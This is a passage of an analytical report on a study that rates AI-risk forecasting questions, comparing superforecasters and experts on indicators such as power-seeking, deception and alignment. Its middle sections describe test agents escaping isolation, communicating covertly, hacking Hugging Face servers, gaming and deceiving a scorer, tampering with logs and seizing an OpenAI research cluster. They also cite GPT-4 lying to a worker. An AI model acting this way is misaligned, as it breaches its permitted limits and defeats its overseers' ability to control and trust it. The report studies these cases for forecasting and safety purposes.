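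Australia's social media law is the hardest case. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can ask for identity documents or use AI to estimate age from a selfie or account activity. The restriction affects a function of the internet, and it passed the three-month minimum in March 2026.

Whether the law affects more than 10% of the population depends on who counts as affected. About a fifth of Australians are under 16, so the law passes the threshold if everyone it covers counts. But toddlers would not have had accounts anyway. Each year of age makes up a little over 1% of the population, so passing 10% would mean including nearly every child from about age seven up to 15. The number of children who would otherwise have had an account may well be below the threshold.

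Responsibility is again unclear, because parliament chose the age limit and the software only estimates who is below it. People aged 16 or over whom the software wrongly judges to be younger have the best claim that AI locked them out, but they are surely far fewer than 10% of Australians. If they could not get their accounts back, their situation would resemble the expert's blacklist on a small scale. Children under 16 are in a different situation, because elected politicians excluded them on purpose and can change the law.

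The two Australian cases show that the wording can produce both false negatives and false positives. Robodebt would probably resolve "no" despite matching most of the expert's idea, and the age limit could resolve "yes" despite matching little of it, if "responsible" and "restricting" are read generously.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold is known to have resolved the question. The Metaculus version, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, is open and has 16 forecasters, while Manifold's has only five traders. The lack of a resolution is at best weak evidence that the Australian age limit doesn't count, because with so few participants, possibly nobody has raised it. A related Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, gives separate odds of extinction with and without administrative disempowerment.

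## The other leading indicators: harm, deception, power-seeking, investment and alignment

Besides administrative disempowerment, forecasters carefully rated twelve questions from the interviews. These cover harm and dangerous behaviour by AI systems, conditions that would make a disaster easier, and alignment. The table shows the average probability each group gave to a "yes" and the average relative risk, which underlie the POM scores that McCaslin and colleagues report.

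| Question | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deaths, ineffective response | 6% | 23.2 | – | – |
| AI in nuclear arms | 18% | 1.5 | – | – |
| Power-seeking AI shut down | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| Deceptive AI | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Cheap extinction-level pathogens | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
| Deep learning revenue | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
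| AI making purchases by itself | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |
| AI arms race | 39% | 1.0 | 38% | 1.1 |
| AI in executive roles | 21% | 1.3 | 46% | 1.2 |
| Failing institutions | 31% | 1.0 | 43% | 0.9 |
| No aligned AGI | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |
| High investment, low safety | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

The experts never rated the two questions with dashes. As with administrative disempowerment, averaging inflates the superforecasters' relative risk for mass deaths.

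### Mass deaths and nuclear weapons

The question about mass deaths came from an expert who pictured AI systems controlling much of the physical world, with lethal results such as a war that the systems had caused, and a policy response that fell short. It resolves "yes" if all of these happen by 2050:

- AI systems cause more than a million deaths in one incident, or in a series of related incidents within a year.
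- A panel of experts finds that no human in charge of the systems intended the deaths.
- Within two years, a panel finds that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

The second condition excludes a general who uses autonomous weapons to carry out a massacre, and a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus. The third excludes disasters that frighten governments into effective action. That leaves cases in which AI has accidentally killed people on a huge scale and people have failed to stop it happening again, and it is hard to think of a stronger warning short of human extinction.

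The superforecasters gave this question a mean POM of 6.34%, their highest for any question, although one forecaster's strong opinion accounts for most of that figure. By October 2026, no AI incident had caused close to a million deaths. If none has by 2050, most of these superforecasters will learn little, because they already expected the answer to be no.

The question on AI in nuclear arms scored 0.68% with the superforecasters. The expert's idea was that countries would bring AI into their nuclear launch process. The question can resolve "yes" by 2030 if a serving official of a nuclear power says that the country has put, or plans to put, an AI system into its "nuclear weapons control system/launch protocol", or if an official blames a nuclear malfunction or launch on an AI system that the government built or bought.

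The first of these may already have happened. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then headed US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command and control but must never make the decisions itself. If software that helps officers interpret warnings counts as part of the control system, his remarks come close to a "yes". The expert was probably more worried about software that takes part in deciding whether to launch, which Cotton ruled out. The indicator's wording covers both uses, though they have very different implications for extinction risk.

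### Power-seeking and the July 2026 breach

The power-seeking question resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it shows power-seeking behaviour. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. The developers can act voluntarily or on a regulator's orders. One instance of any of these behaviours is enough, as long as the system acts autonomously:

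- obtaining a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons
- spreading copies of itself, or getting round its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it
- hacking

The question had a mean POM of 1.59% among superforecasters and 3.00% among experts. Unlike the question about mass deaths, it did well on the study's checks for outliers in the superforecasters' ratings.

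An incident in July 2026 comes close to meeting these criteria. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and put the agents in isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

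The list includes hacking and evading developers' restraints. The agents were told to exploit certain test software, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes their conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million. The study's reference case, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017.

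It is unclear whether OpenAI's response counts as "disable or destroy". OpenAI stopped the test runs, delayed some of its training and quarantined the prototype's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A quarantined model cannot act, so it is disabled in the normal sense of the word. But OpenAI could lift the quarantine, and it gave up little because the model was never going on sale. The expert's prompt was "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system", which suggests a harder choice. On the literal wording the answer is probably "yes", but someone who thinks "disable" means something permanent could reasonably disagree. McCaslin and colleagues posted the question on public platforms in August 2024, so people who had no part in writing it may decide the answer.

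OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 are harder to classify. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions. Stopping training does not disable an existing model. Stopping tool use comes closer to disabling it, because a model that can only produce text cannot hack anything, but a pause is temporary. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Withholding a model from customers would not meet the criterion, because the model may still be running inside the company.

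The theory that makes power-seeking a warning sign predicts that a system pursuing almost any difficult goal will tend to gather access and resources because they are useful for the goal. OpenAI's account of the July agents fits this well, since some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected credentials and access that might help the whole group. OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the exercises. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found no malicious intent, and quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These accounts suggest that the agents were not seeking power at all, but a lack of malice is consistent with the theory.

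Other details make the incident look more like a fault in how OpenAI trained and tested the model than a general drive for power. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because the published description of the test said the scorer also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Training may also have rewarded this kind of conduct, since OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype.

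Outside scrutiny was limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The investigation therefore largely missed the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, in which they gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. That attack is the most direct evidence of whether the agents would act against their developer.

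OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Superforecasters need not now multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.4, because the forecasters were averaging over everything that could produce a "yes" by 2050, including conflicts in the 2040s with much more capable systems. A "yes" in 2026 shows that such behaviour can appear early, but also that a test failure with no reported deaths can satisfy the question's wording.

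An early "yes" would also settle the question, so a second, worse incident could not change the answer. The experts would have cut their estimates by about 40% if no such shutdown happened before 2050, and they could no longer make that cut. To keep learning from this indicator, forecasters would need a new version with a higher threshold, such as a shutdown of a system already on sale.

### Deception

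McCaslin and colleagues summarise the deception question as a finding, after a "costly incident", that a top company's AI system behaved deceptively. The full criteria are much easier to meet. Any one of these by 2030 is enough:

- A system from one of the top three AI companies does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or a regulator reports that the system acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers. Concealment counts, even if passive.
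- A system from one of those companies does at least $10,000 of damage through an unintended action, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
- A top company publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively or intentionally misrepresented its goals.

Only the second requires a minimum cost, and that minimum, $10,000, is less than the average non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer (about $14,000).

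The question scored 0.98% with the superforecasters and 0.85% with the experts, but for different reasons. The superforecasters thought a "yes" fairly unlikely and would have tripled their estimates on average after one. The experts thought a "yes" likely, at 66%, and would have raised their estimates by only about a tenth, so a "no" would have been more informative to them.

The Hugging Face incident may satisfy the first criterion, since OpenAI's report is a company's own inquiry into actions it calls unintended. However, OpenAI attributes these actions to reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. It does not list deception separately. The outside investigators come closer to reporting deception. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings in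 a post, says the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

Tampering with logs is an attempt at concealment, but the scorer is a computer program, and the criterion requires deception of "developers or deployers". Fooling a company's scorer arguably fools the company, because people rely on the score, but one could also argue that the agents were simply trying to pass an automatic check. There is also a procedural doubt, because METR and Redwood are neither the company nor a regulator, although OpenAI invited them in. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, partly to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months.

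The third criterion makes this argument almost unnecessary, because companies were reporting deceptive behaviour years before the breach. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that, during a safety test, GPT-4 had claimed to have a vision impairment to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In its September 2024 safety report on o1-preview, OpenAI said that a monitor had flagged just under 1% of the model's answers as deceptive. A literal reader could have answered "yes" four months before the superforecasters rated the question, though a strict reader might dismiss the first case because testers had set up the situation, and the second because many of the flagged answers were closer to invented facts than to schemes.

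Most of the forecasters evidently had something more serious than an ordinary safety report in mind, since they put the chance of a "yes" at only 32%. If a resolver accepts such a report as enough, that "yes" will not be the evidence they said would triple their estimates.

### Conditions that would make a disaster easier

The pathogen question had a mean POM of 1.37% among the superforecasters and 0.18% among the experts. Its criteria cover only what a panel of experts believes about the feasibility and cost of an extinction-level pathogen, and do not mention AI.

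McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions may do well because they leave out human motives. To answer a question about a terrorist using AI to build a weapon, forecasters must judge whether anyone would want to and would succeed, and many people find each step improbable or disagree about it. They don't have to make these judgements when the question is only whether the weapon is possible. That question also addresses a sceptic's basic doubt about extinction from AI, which is how software could kill nearly everyone. An expert who already thinks a hostile superintelligent system would find a way learns little from hearing that one particular way is feasible. The average relative risk among the five experts was below 1, so at least one of them would have lowered their estimate after a "yes".

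The question cannot resolve without a suitable panel, and nobody is known to have convened one. If nobody does by 2030, a literal reading gives "no", regardless of what has happened in biology.

Deep learning revenue scored 1.68% with the superforecasters and 0.64% with the experts. Fast revenue growth would pay for larger models, give companies a reason to release them quickly, and suggest that the systems were useful enough to replace a lot of human work. The question resolves "yes" if revenue at least doubles over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four named market research firms. Revenue would have to grow by about 41% a year, reaching more than eleven times its 2023 level by 2030.

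The leading AI companies have grown much faster than this. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A question about OpenAI alone would look like a clear "yes" for the first half of the period.

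However, the question covers all deep learning revenue, and much of that comes from older uses such as image recognition and product recommendations, which may grow more slowly. Each market research firm also decides what to include, such as chips or consulting, so one firm may report a doubling when the other three do not. The question is resolved using the highest figure.

The question is also strict about timing. If revenue triples in the first two years and grows by 80% over the next two, it will be 5.4 times its original level, more than the fourfold growth that two doublings would give. The question will still resolve "no", because revenue did not double in the second period. The wording does not specify whether the two-year periods can overlap. If they can, there are six to pass, ending with 2028–2030, and one bad year could easily lead to a "no". The strong growth up to 2026 therefore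 makes a "yes" more likely but does not guarantee it. That growth has also provided part of the question's information early, so forecasters who have watched it should already have revised their estimates.

Autonomous purchasing shows the opposite preference, with 0.02% from the superforecasters and 0.98% from the experts. The expert's original idea was AI buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year by itself. That is a tiny amount for the world economy, and the question writers raised the bar. The question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, any of these happens:

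- A senior executive of a large manufacturer, retailer or wholesaler says AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing functions autonomously.
- A survey of chief executives shows that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, complete 10% of their purchasing through AI without direct human involvement.
- AI products designed to make complex, novel purchases autonomously earn at least $10 billion or have at least a million users.

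The superforecasters apparently saw this as just office automation, and their average relative risk was 1.0. The four experts who rated it would have raised their estimates by about 60% on average. One plausible reason is that a company has to trust an AI system to act alone before letting it spend money, and many people who worry about AI think the danger comes from systems that act rather than answer questions.

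The first and third criteria are weak tests of that trust. Thousands of companies are large enough for the first, and a claim by one executive is enough to meet it, even though that claim may be closer to marketing than measurement. Under the third, a million people could be using a shopping assistant by 2030 without letting it decide much. An assistant that finds a pair of shoes and waits for approval is hardly autonomous, but one that orders groceries without asking might count if a resolver thought the task complex enough. By late 2026 the answer depended mostly on how strictly one read "autonomously", "complex" and "novel".

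The remaining three questions in this group were not very informative for most forecasters. The one about an AI arms race scored 0.26% with the superforecasters and 0.37% with the experts. Both groups gave an arms race close to a 40% chance, so the low scores came from how little it would have changed their estimates of the risk. They may have already assumed intense competition when they made those estimates.

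The question about executives scored 0.26% and 1.12%. It resolves "yes" by 2050 if three current or former executives of S&P 500 companies say that AI performs 90% of the duties of at least one top job at their company, or if research productivity, the growth in economic efficiency per researcher, rises above its 1930 level. The question about failing institutions scored about 0.25% with both groups. It covers charitable giving by rich Americans, corruption in the United States or European Union, and the spread of autocracy, any of which could worsen for reasons unrelated to AI.

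### Alignment

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about "No aligned AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The question's mean POM was 14.71% among the experts, the highest score in the study, and 0.37% among the superforecasters. After a "yes", the experts would have raised their estimates by about half, while the superforecasters would have lowered theirs by about a fifth.

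The question resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system meets all of these conditions:

- It scores at least 75% on every subject in a test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, and at least 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.
- A panel finds that it performs well on the best available alignment tests.
- In a survey of leading safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that it really is aligned and not just pretending, and fewer than 10% are less than 50% confident.

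A "yes" therefore covers both a world where nobody has built AGI by 2070 and one where AGI exists but nobody has shown that it is aligned. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought mostly of the first. The table shows how this could work for a sceptic and a worried expert. The figures are made up but close to the two groups' averages.

| | No AGI by 2070 | AGI, but none shown to be aligned | AGI shown to be aligned |
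|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: chance of this world | 30% | 4% | 66% |
| Sceptic: risk of extinction in it | 0.02% | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| Expert: chance of this world | 6% | 40% | 54% |
| Expert: risk of extinction in it | 1% | 29% | 10% |

A "yes" lowers the sceptic's estimate from 0.25% to 0.19%, because nearly nine-tenths of their "yes" worlds have no AGI. It raises the expert's estimate from 17% to 25%, because nearly nine-tenths of their "yes" worlds contain AGI that nobody has shown to be aligned.

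The sceptic in this example thinks extinction is more than five times as likely if AGI exists without proof of alignment as it is if the proof exists. This difference is hard to see in the results because the question groups worlds where AGI exists without proof with a much larger number where there is no AGI to align. Asking "if AGI exists by 2070, will anyone have shown that it is aligned?" would separate the two cases. The superforecasters' low score is therefore poor evidence that they consider alignment unimportant.

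The question scored highly among experts despite a modest relative risk of 1.5, perhaps because much of its value comes from a "no". Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 10%, considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and thinks extinction impossible once someone has shown that AGI is aligned. A "yes" would only double their estimate to 20%, but a "no" would reduce it to zero, and the question would have a POM of 23%. Few experts would drop to zero, but anyone who thinks alignment is the main problem should expect a large fall in risk if somebody solves it.

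The criteria may not measure what these experts cared about. The two ability tests were hard for AI models in 2022. The largest version of GPT-3 had averaged 43.9% on the first, and DeepMind's AlphaCode solved fewer than 10% of the programming problems even with five attempts at each. Leading models have since improved so much that the obstacle may now be the 75% minimum in every subject rather than general ability. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked part of the 57-subject test and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. If enough of the official answers are wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would fail, and the forecasting question could resolve "yes" because the exam was faulty.

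The survey condition is also demanding, because more than 90% of leading safety researchers would have to think the system at least as likely to be aligned as not. In a field with so much disagreement, a small pessimistic minority could prevent this even if the system were aligned.

The question about high investment and low safety scored 10.19% with the experts and 0.54% with the superforecasters. Its three-year window opens when total world spending on computing power for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. The question resolves "yes" if, within that window, more than half of a panel strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that "most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous". It also requires that there be no year in which mentions of AI safety and alignment in the US Congress come within 20% of mentions of the pandemic in 2021.

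Covid dominated politics in 2021, so Congress could discuss AI safety constantly and still fall far short of that level. The indicator therefore depends mostly on the panel. The people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 would nominate its members. Open Philanthropy paid for the conditional-trees study and was a major funder of AI safety research, so it would know the relevant experts well. But its former leaders might choose people who are more worried than the field as a whole, so a sceptic could reasonably expect to learn less from the panel than a worried expert would.

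The experts' POM of 10.19% probably reflects one or two strong opinions, since only five people answered and their average z-score was slightly below zero. The superforecasters' POM was low, but their average z-score of 0.67 was their highest for any question.

Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Worldwide spending may therefore already have reached $1 trillion, depending on how much of it counts as computing power for machine learning. If so, the three-year period has begun and the panel should meet before 2030, four decades earlier than the question's nominal date.

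Such a panel could consider the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, as did the complex cheating. This suggests that ordinary training can make a model less safe as well as more capable. However, the test had removed protections that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company says those would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, so the incident does not prove that useful products have to be dangerous.

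### What each group learns from

McCaslin and colleagues tentatively conclude from the ratings that superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while experts valued both those and questions about alignment. The interviews were consistent with this. All three superforecasters named signs of concrete harm, while ten of the 21 experts named signs of concrete harm and fifteen named signs of alignment.

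Their explanation is that sceptics see alignment as a technical problem like others that engineers have solved, and expect workable solutions when the need arises. Sceptics would therefore see an alignment problem still unsolved in 2040 as unfinished work. They would find a million deaths followed by a failed response much harder to dismiss, because it would show that the usual process of fixing things had broken down. An expert who thinks alignment may be impossible to solve in time would already see slow research as a bad sign, before any deaths occurred.

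This is a reasonable account, but the ratings only weakly support it. The questions about mass deaths and administrative disempowerment best fit the superforecasters' preference for indicators of harm, but each has a high mean rating because of one person. The superforecasters agreed most that the pathogen question was informative, and it concerns a possibility rather than a harm. The revenue question came second among their 2030 questions. The experts never saw the question about mass deaths, so we don't know whether they would have rated the clearest example of harm above alignment.

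The experts' preference for alignment questions is also hard to separate from a preference for later questions. Both of the alignment questions they rated highly resolve by 2070, while most of the questions they were shown about harm or behaviour resolve by 2030. They found later questions much more informative in general (p = 0.043). The 2030 question closest to alignment, on deception, scored below 1%. A fair comparison would need alignment and harm questions with the same resolution date.

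Differences between individual questions are less certain because each question had only four to six experts. Even the gap between "no aligned AGI" (14.71%) and failing institutions (0.25%) was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.638).

Rosenberg and colleagues' project with 22 sceptics and worried participants, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, offers some support. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its sceptics also favoured concrete harms, and its worried participants favoured advanced capabilities and alignment. But the two studies' participants overlapped, so the similar results partly reflect the same people giving the same opinions twice.

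McCaslin and colleagues suggest that regulators who mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight. This suggestion follows the experts' ratings, in which revenue scored low. The superforecasters rated revenue above deception and both alignment questions, so a regulator who trusted them more would keep tracking financial signals.

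## How the selected questions compare with popular ones on forecasting platforms

The conditional-trees method is worth the effort only if it produces better questions than people can already find. Public forecasting platforms had hundreds of open AI questions at the time of the study, so McCaslin and colleagues had superforecasters rate ten popular ones in the same way as thirteen of their own.

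### The ten platform questions

The researchers collected 265 AI questions due to resolve in 2027 or later, about 95% of them from Metaculus and Manifold. From these they picked yes-or-no questions that had attracted many different users. They counted users rather than forecasts or trades because a few people who update often can inflate those totals. They also limited the number of questions by public figures such as the writers Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose following seemed to explain much of their questions' popularity. They also chose some questions because they were the leading ones on a particular topic, and they left out questions directly about whether AI would cause extinction.

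In the main survey, all eight superforecasters rated two of the ten questions. Seven of them rated the other eight questions in the supplementary survey. The table shows each question's mean POM.

| Platform question | Period | POM |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | By 2030 | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass the Turing test set for a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor? | By 2030 | 0.27% |
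| Will emulating a human brain be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | Later | 0.23% |
| Will a machine outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam? | Later | 0.14% |
| Will the United States legally limit computing capacity? | Later | 0.13% |
| Will Americans consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change? | By 2030 | 0.12% |
| Will an AI read a novel and reliably answer questions about it? | By 2030 | 0.05% |
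| Will the RoboCup organisation say robots have met its ultimate goal in football? | Later | 0.02% |
| Will an AI generate a high-quality full-length film from a prompt? | By 2030 | 0.00% |
| Will a large language model beat a top chess grandmaster? | By 2030 | 0.00% |

The film question had 1,023 traders on Manifold, more than any other AI question there, yet the superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from it. Some questions scored low for reasons other than the event being unlikely. The superforecasters gave the machine a 53% chance of beating the graduate students, but on average their estimate of extinction risk would not have changed if it did.

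### The size of the gap

Nine of the thirteen tree questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues report that, among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

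On average, learning the answer to a 2030 tree question would remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.12% for a platform question.

One or two questions account for much of the difference in averages. The rounded scores give ratios of about ten for 2030 and twelve for the later dates, slightly higher than the published ones. Removing the question about administrative disempowerment lowers the 2030 ratio to about seven, and removing the one about mass deaths lowers the later ratio to under five. The ratio of the two sets' medians, which avoids this problem, is more than eleven for 2030 but just over three for the later dates, so the 2030 gap is more robust.

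The later result is still stronger in one respect than its p-value suggests, because all six later tree questions scored higher than all four later platform questions. If the two sources were equally good and the scores were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 210 times. The averages probably differ less clearly because the question about mass deaths makes up two-thirds of the tree questions' combined score. But the scores all come from the same few people, and some margins are tiny. Two tree questions scored 0.26%, and another panel might easily rank them below the platform question on brain emulation, which scored 0.23%.

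### How much of the gap comes from selection

The study compared thirteen of the 75 questions generated with conditional trees against questions from forecasting platforms. The researchers selected most of the thirteen for careful rating because somebody had already rated them highly, and they chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The result is therefore about some of the best conditional-trees questions, although the abstract describes it as one about "the average conditional trees-generated question".

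A made-up example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose that in both sources one question in ten scores 3% and the rest score 0.1%. Researchers filter the first source, and four of the thirteen questions they rate score 3%, so the average is about 1%. They then take ten questions from the second source without regard to how informative they are. There is a 35% chance that all ten score 0.1%, which would make the first source look ten times better even though the two are equally good.

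The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the superforecasters who judged it had helped choose the tree questions with their one-minute ratings. This probably matters little for the 2030 questions, where the quick ratings barely predicted the full scores, but it matters more for the later questions. The question about mass deaths already had the highest mean of those in the quick round, so its high score in the comparison was predictable.

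Looking only at the four questions that the experts' stand-ins chose reduces the circularity. Those questions averaged 0.69%, between five and six times the average for the platform questions. The revenue question accounts for most of that, but the other three averaged about three times the platform figure. This suggests that the superforecasters' earlier ratings do not explain the whole gap, though the stand-ins were also choosing their favourites from a long list.

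The two questions the researchers drew at random from the bottom half of the list scored about the same as the platform questions. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. Two questions are a small sample, and a random draw from all 75 would probably have scored higher. Still, the results suggest that an expert interview does not by itself make a question informative, and that much of the selected questions' advantage comes from filtering.

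The researchers could have filtered the platform questions too. At a minute each, a superforecaster could have rated all 265 in about four and a half hours, and the study could then have compared the best questions from each source. That might have changed the result, because none of the ten platform questions was about harm caused by AI, although the researchers had put 27 of the 265 in that category. The two tree questions that the superforecasters scored highest were both about harm. They never rated the platform question of whether an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032.

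### What the experts made of them

The ninefold figure is based only on the superforecasters' opinions. The concerned experts rated just two platform questions and scored them very differently. Their scores put the Turing test bet last of the 13 questions in the main survey, at 0.15%, and the exam against graduate students third, at 4.19%, ahead of nine of the eleven tree questions. The exam scored more than three times as high as administrative disempowerment, which had come first among the experts' 2030 questions.

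Only four experts rated the exam question, and they generally found later questions more informative, so its third-place ranking may not mean much. But anyone who shares the experts' worries about advanced capabilities could have found this question on Metaculus without interviewing anyone.

### The case for the comparison

McCaslin and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because platforms mainly try to make accurate predictions and let users choose what to forecast, so the popular questions tend to be interesting in themselves. The five most popular questions on Metaculus on 25 July 2024 included who would be the next US president and who would be the Democratic nominee for vice-president. The researchers thought only one of the five, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something more important. They present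 the comparison as a demonstration of method and expect the figures to change significantly with more participants.

They still consider it useful to people who plan or make policy. Informative questions are more likely to matter for future decisions, so it may be worth spending resources to find them rather than relying on what the platforms offer. An earlier review, *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (Sempere, 2021), gives this some support. Sempere judged that most Metaculus questions don't directly influence decisions, while a few combine large scope, relevance to decisions and a good fit with forecasters' abilities. This is one person's estimate and uses a different standard from value of information, but it also implies that popularity is a poor guide.

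The argument is a good reason not to choose questions by popularity. It is a weaker reason to use interviews, because the study did not compare interviews with the easier option of searching the platforms' existing questions for informative ones.

### Topics

The researchers also compared the topics of the two full sets. Three of them each sorted the 75 tree questions into their own categories. The team then used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the main patterns in data, to merge these categories into four broad topics, which they applied to both sets. A question could have more than one topic, so the percentages are shares of all the labels.

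| Topic | Tree questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (AI capabilities and investment) | 36% (44 labels) | 48% (191) |
| Social, political and economic | 24% (29) | 33% (131) |
| Alignment | 20% (25) | 12% (47) |
| Harms from AI | 20% (25) | 7% (27) |

McCaslin and colleagues conclude that platforms may under-represent some of the experts' priorities. The shares of questions on each topic support this, but the totals do not. The platforms had nearly twice as many alignment questions as the tree set and slightly more questions about harm, along with a great many about capabilities.

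The topic shares also depend on whom the researchers interviewed. Most of the experts thought extinction from AI fairly likely and many worked on preventing it, so they naturally talked about alignment and harm. Interviews with economists might have produced a set of questions closer to the platforms' mix. A topic's share also doesn't measure how useful its questions are to a particular forecaster. More alignment questions would suit the experts, but the superforecasters gave low scores to both of the leading ones.

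### Whether the questions were new

To see how much the interviews had added, Tegan McCaslin compared the alignment questions with their closest equivalents on the platforms. She scored each expert prompt from 0 (a single platform question captured it completely) to 1 (no platform question captured any of it).

The 25 alignment questions yielded 31 prompts to score because some questions belonged to more than one theme. Existing platform questions mostly or wholly captured two of the prompts and partly captured twelve. The other seventeen were mostly or wholly new, and the average score was 0.67. In the closest match, a platform question about an AI malfunction specified the same numbers of deaths and dollars as an expert's prompt. No existing question resembled a prompt about the next generation of machine-learning researchers having an "alignment-friendly culture". The themes that existing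 questions covered least were power-seeking by AI systems and developers' attitudes to safety.

McCaslin also scored the questions' final wording, and the average was similar, at 0.71. Scores for individual questions often rose or fell, so the writers made some ideas more distinctive and others less so.

The exercise is only suggestive. One person did all the scoring. She had conducted 11 of the 24 interviews and helped write the questions, so she knew which set each question came from and had reason to notice what was special about her own. She looked only at alignment, which the team had chosen because the two sets differed so much on that topic. Her method also favoured high scores because she compared each prompt with one platform question at a time. If two platform questions each covered half of an expert's idea, the prompt would still count as only partly captured. This made prompts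 that joined several conditions with AND especially likely to look new.

A question can also be novel without being especially informative. The superforecasters rated the question about AI making purchases by itself, which came from an expert interview, below seven of the ten platform questions.

### Whether platforms now rank questions by informativeness

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues reported that no public platform had applied a measure like value of information to its questions or rewarded people for writing informative ones. They had discussed the idea with Metaculus and hoped that platforms would let users sort questions by such a measure. There is no clear public evidence that any platform has done so since.

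In a post about its plans, Metaculus asked of forecasting questions, "Would a definite answer actually change anyone's mind?", and promised a series of experiments. In August 2025 it announced an experimental feature called Question Links, but a link between two questions does not measure how much the answer to one would change a forecast of the other. Its leaderboard for question writers ranks them by how many forecasters their questions attract, so the film question would have earned its author more credit than almost any of the tree questions could.

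One obstacle is time. At the study's recommended 20 minutes per question, each forecaster would need about 88 hours to rate the 265 platform questions. Language models may eventually reduce this time. *CruxBench* evaluates large numbers of model-written questions for informativeness, whereas earlier forecasting benchmarks mostly measured accuracy. It is a research test and does not rank the questions on any platform.

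Metaculus already has a question format, the conditional pair, that could supply the numbers needed to calculate value of information. When McCaslin and colleagues posted four of their indicators there on 12 August 2024, they added four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if the indicator occurs and if it does not. The formula requires only those two estimates and a forecast of the indicator itself. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped the public versions would bring in more data than its small panels could.

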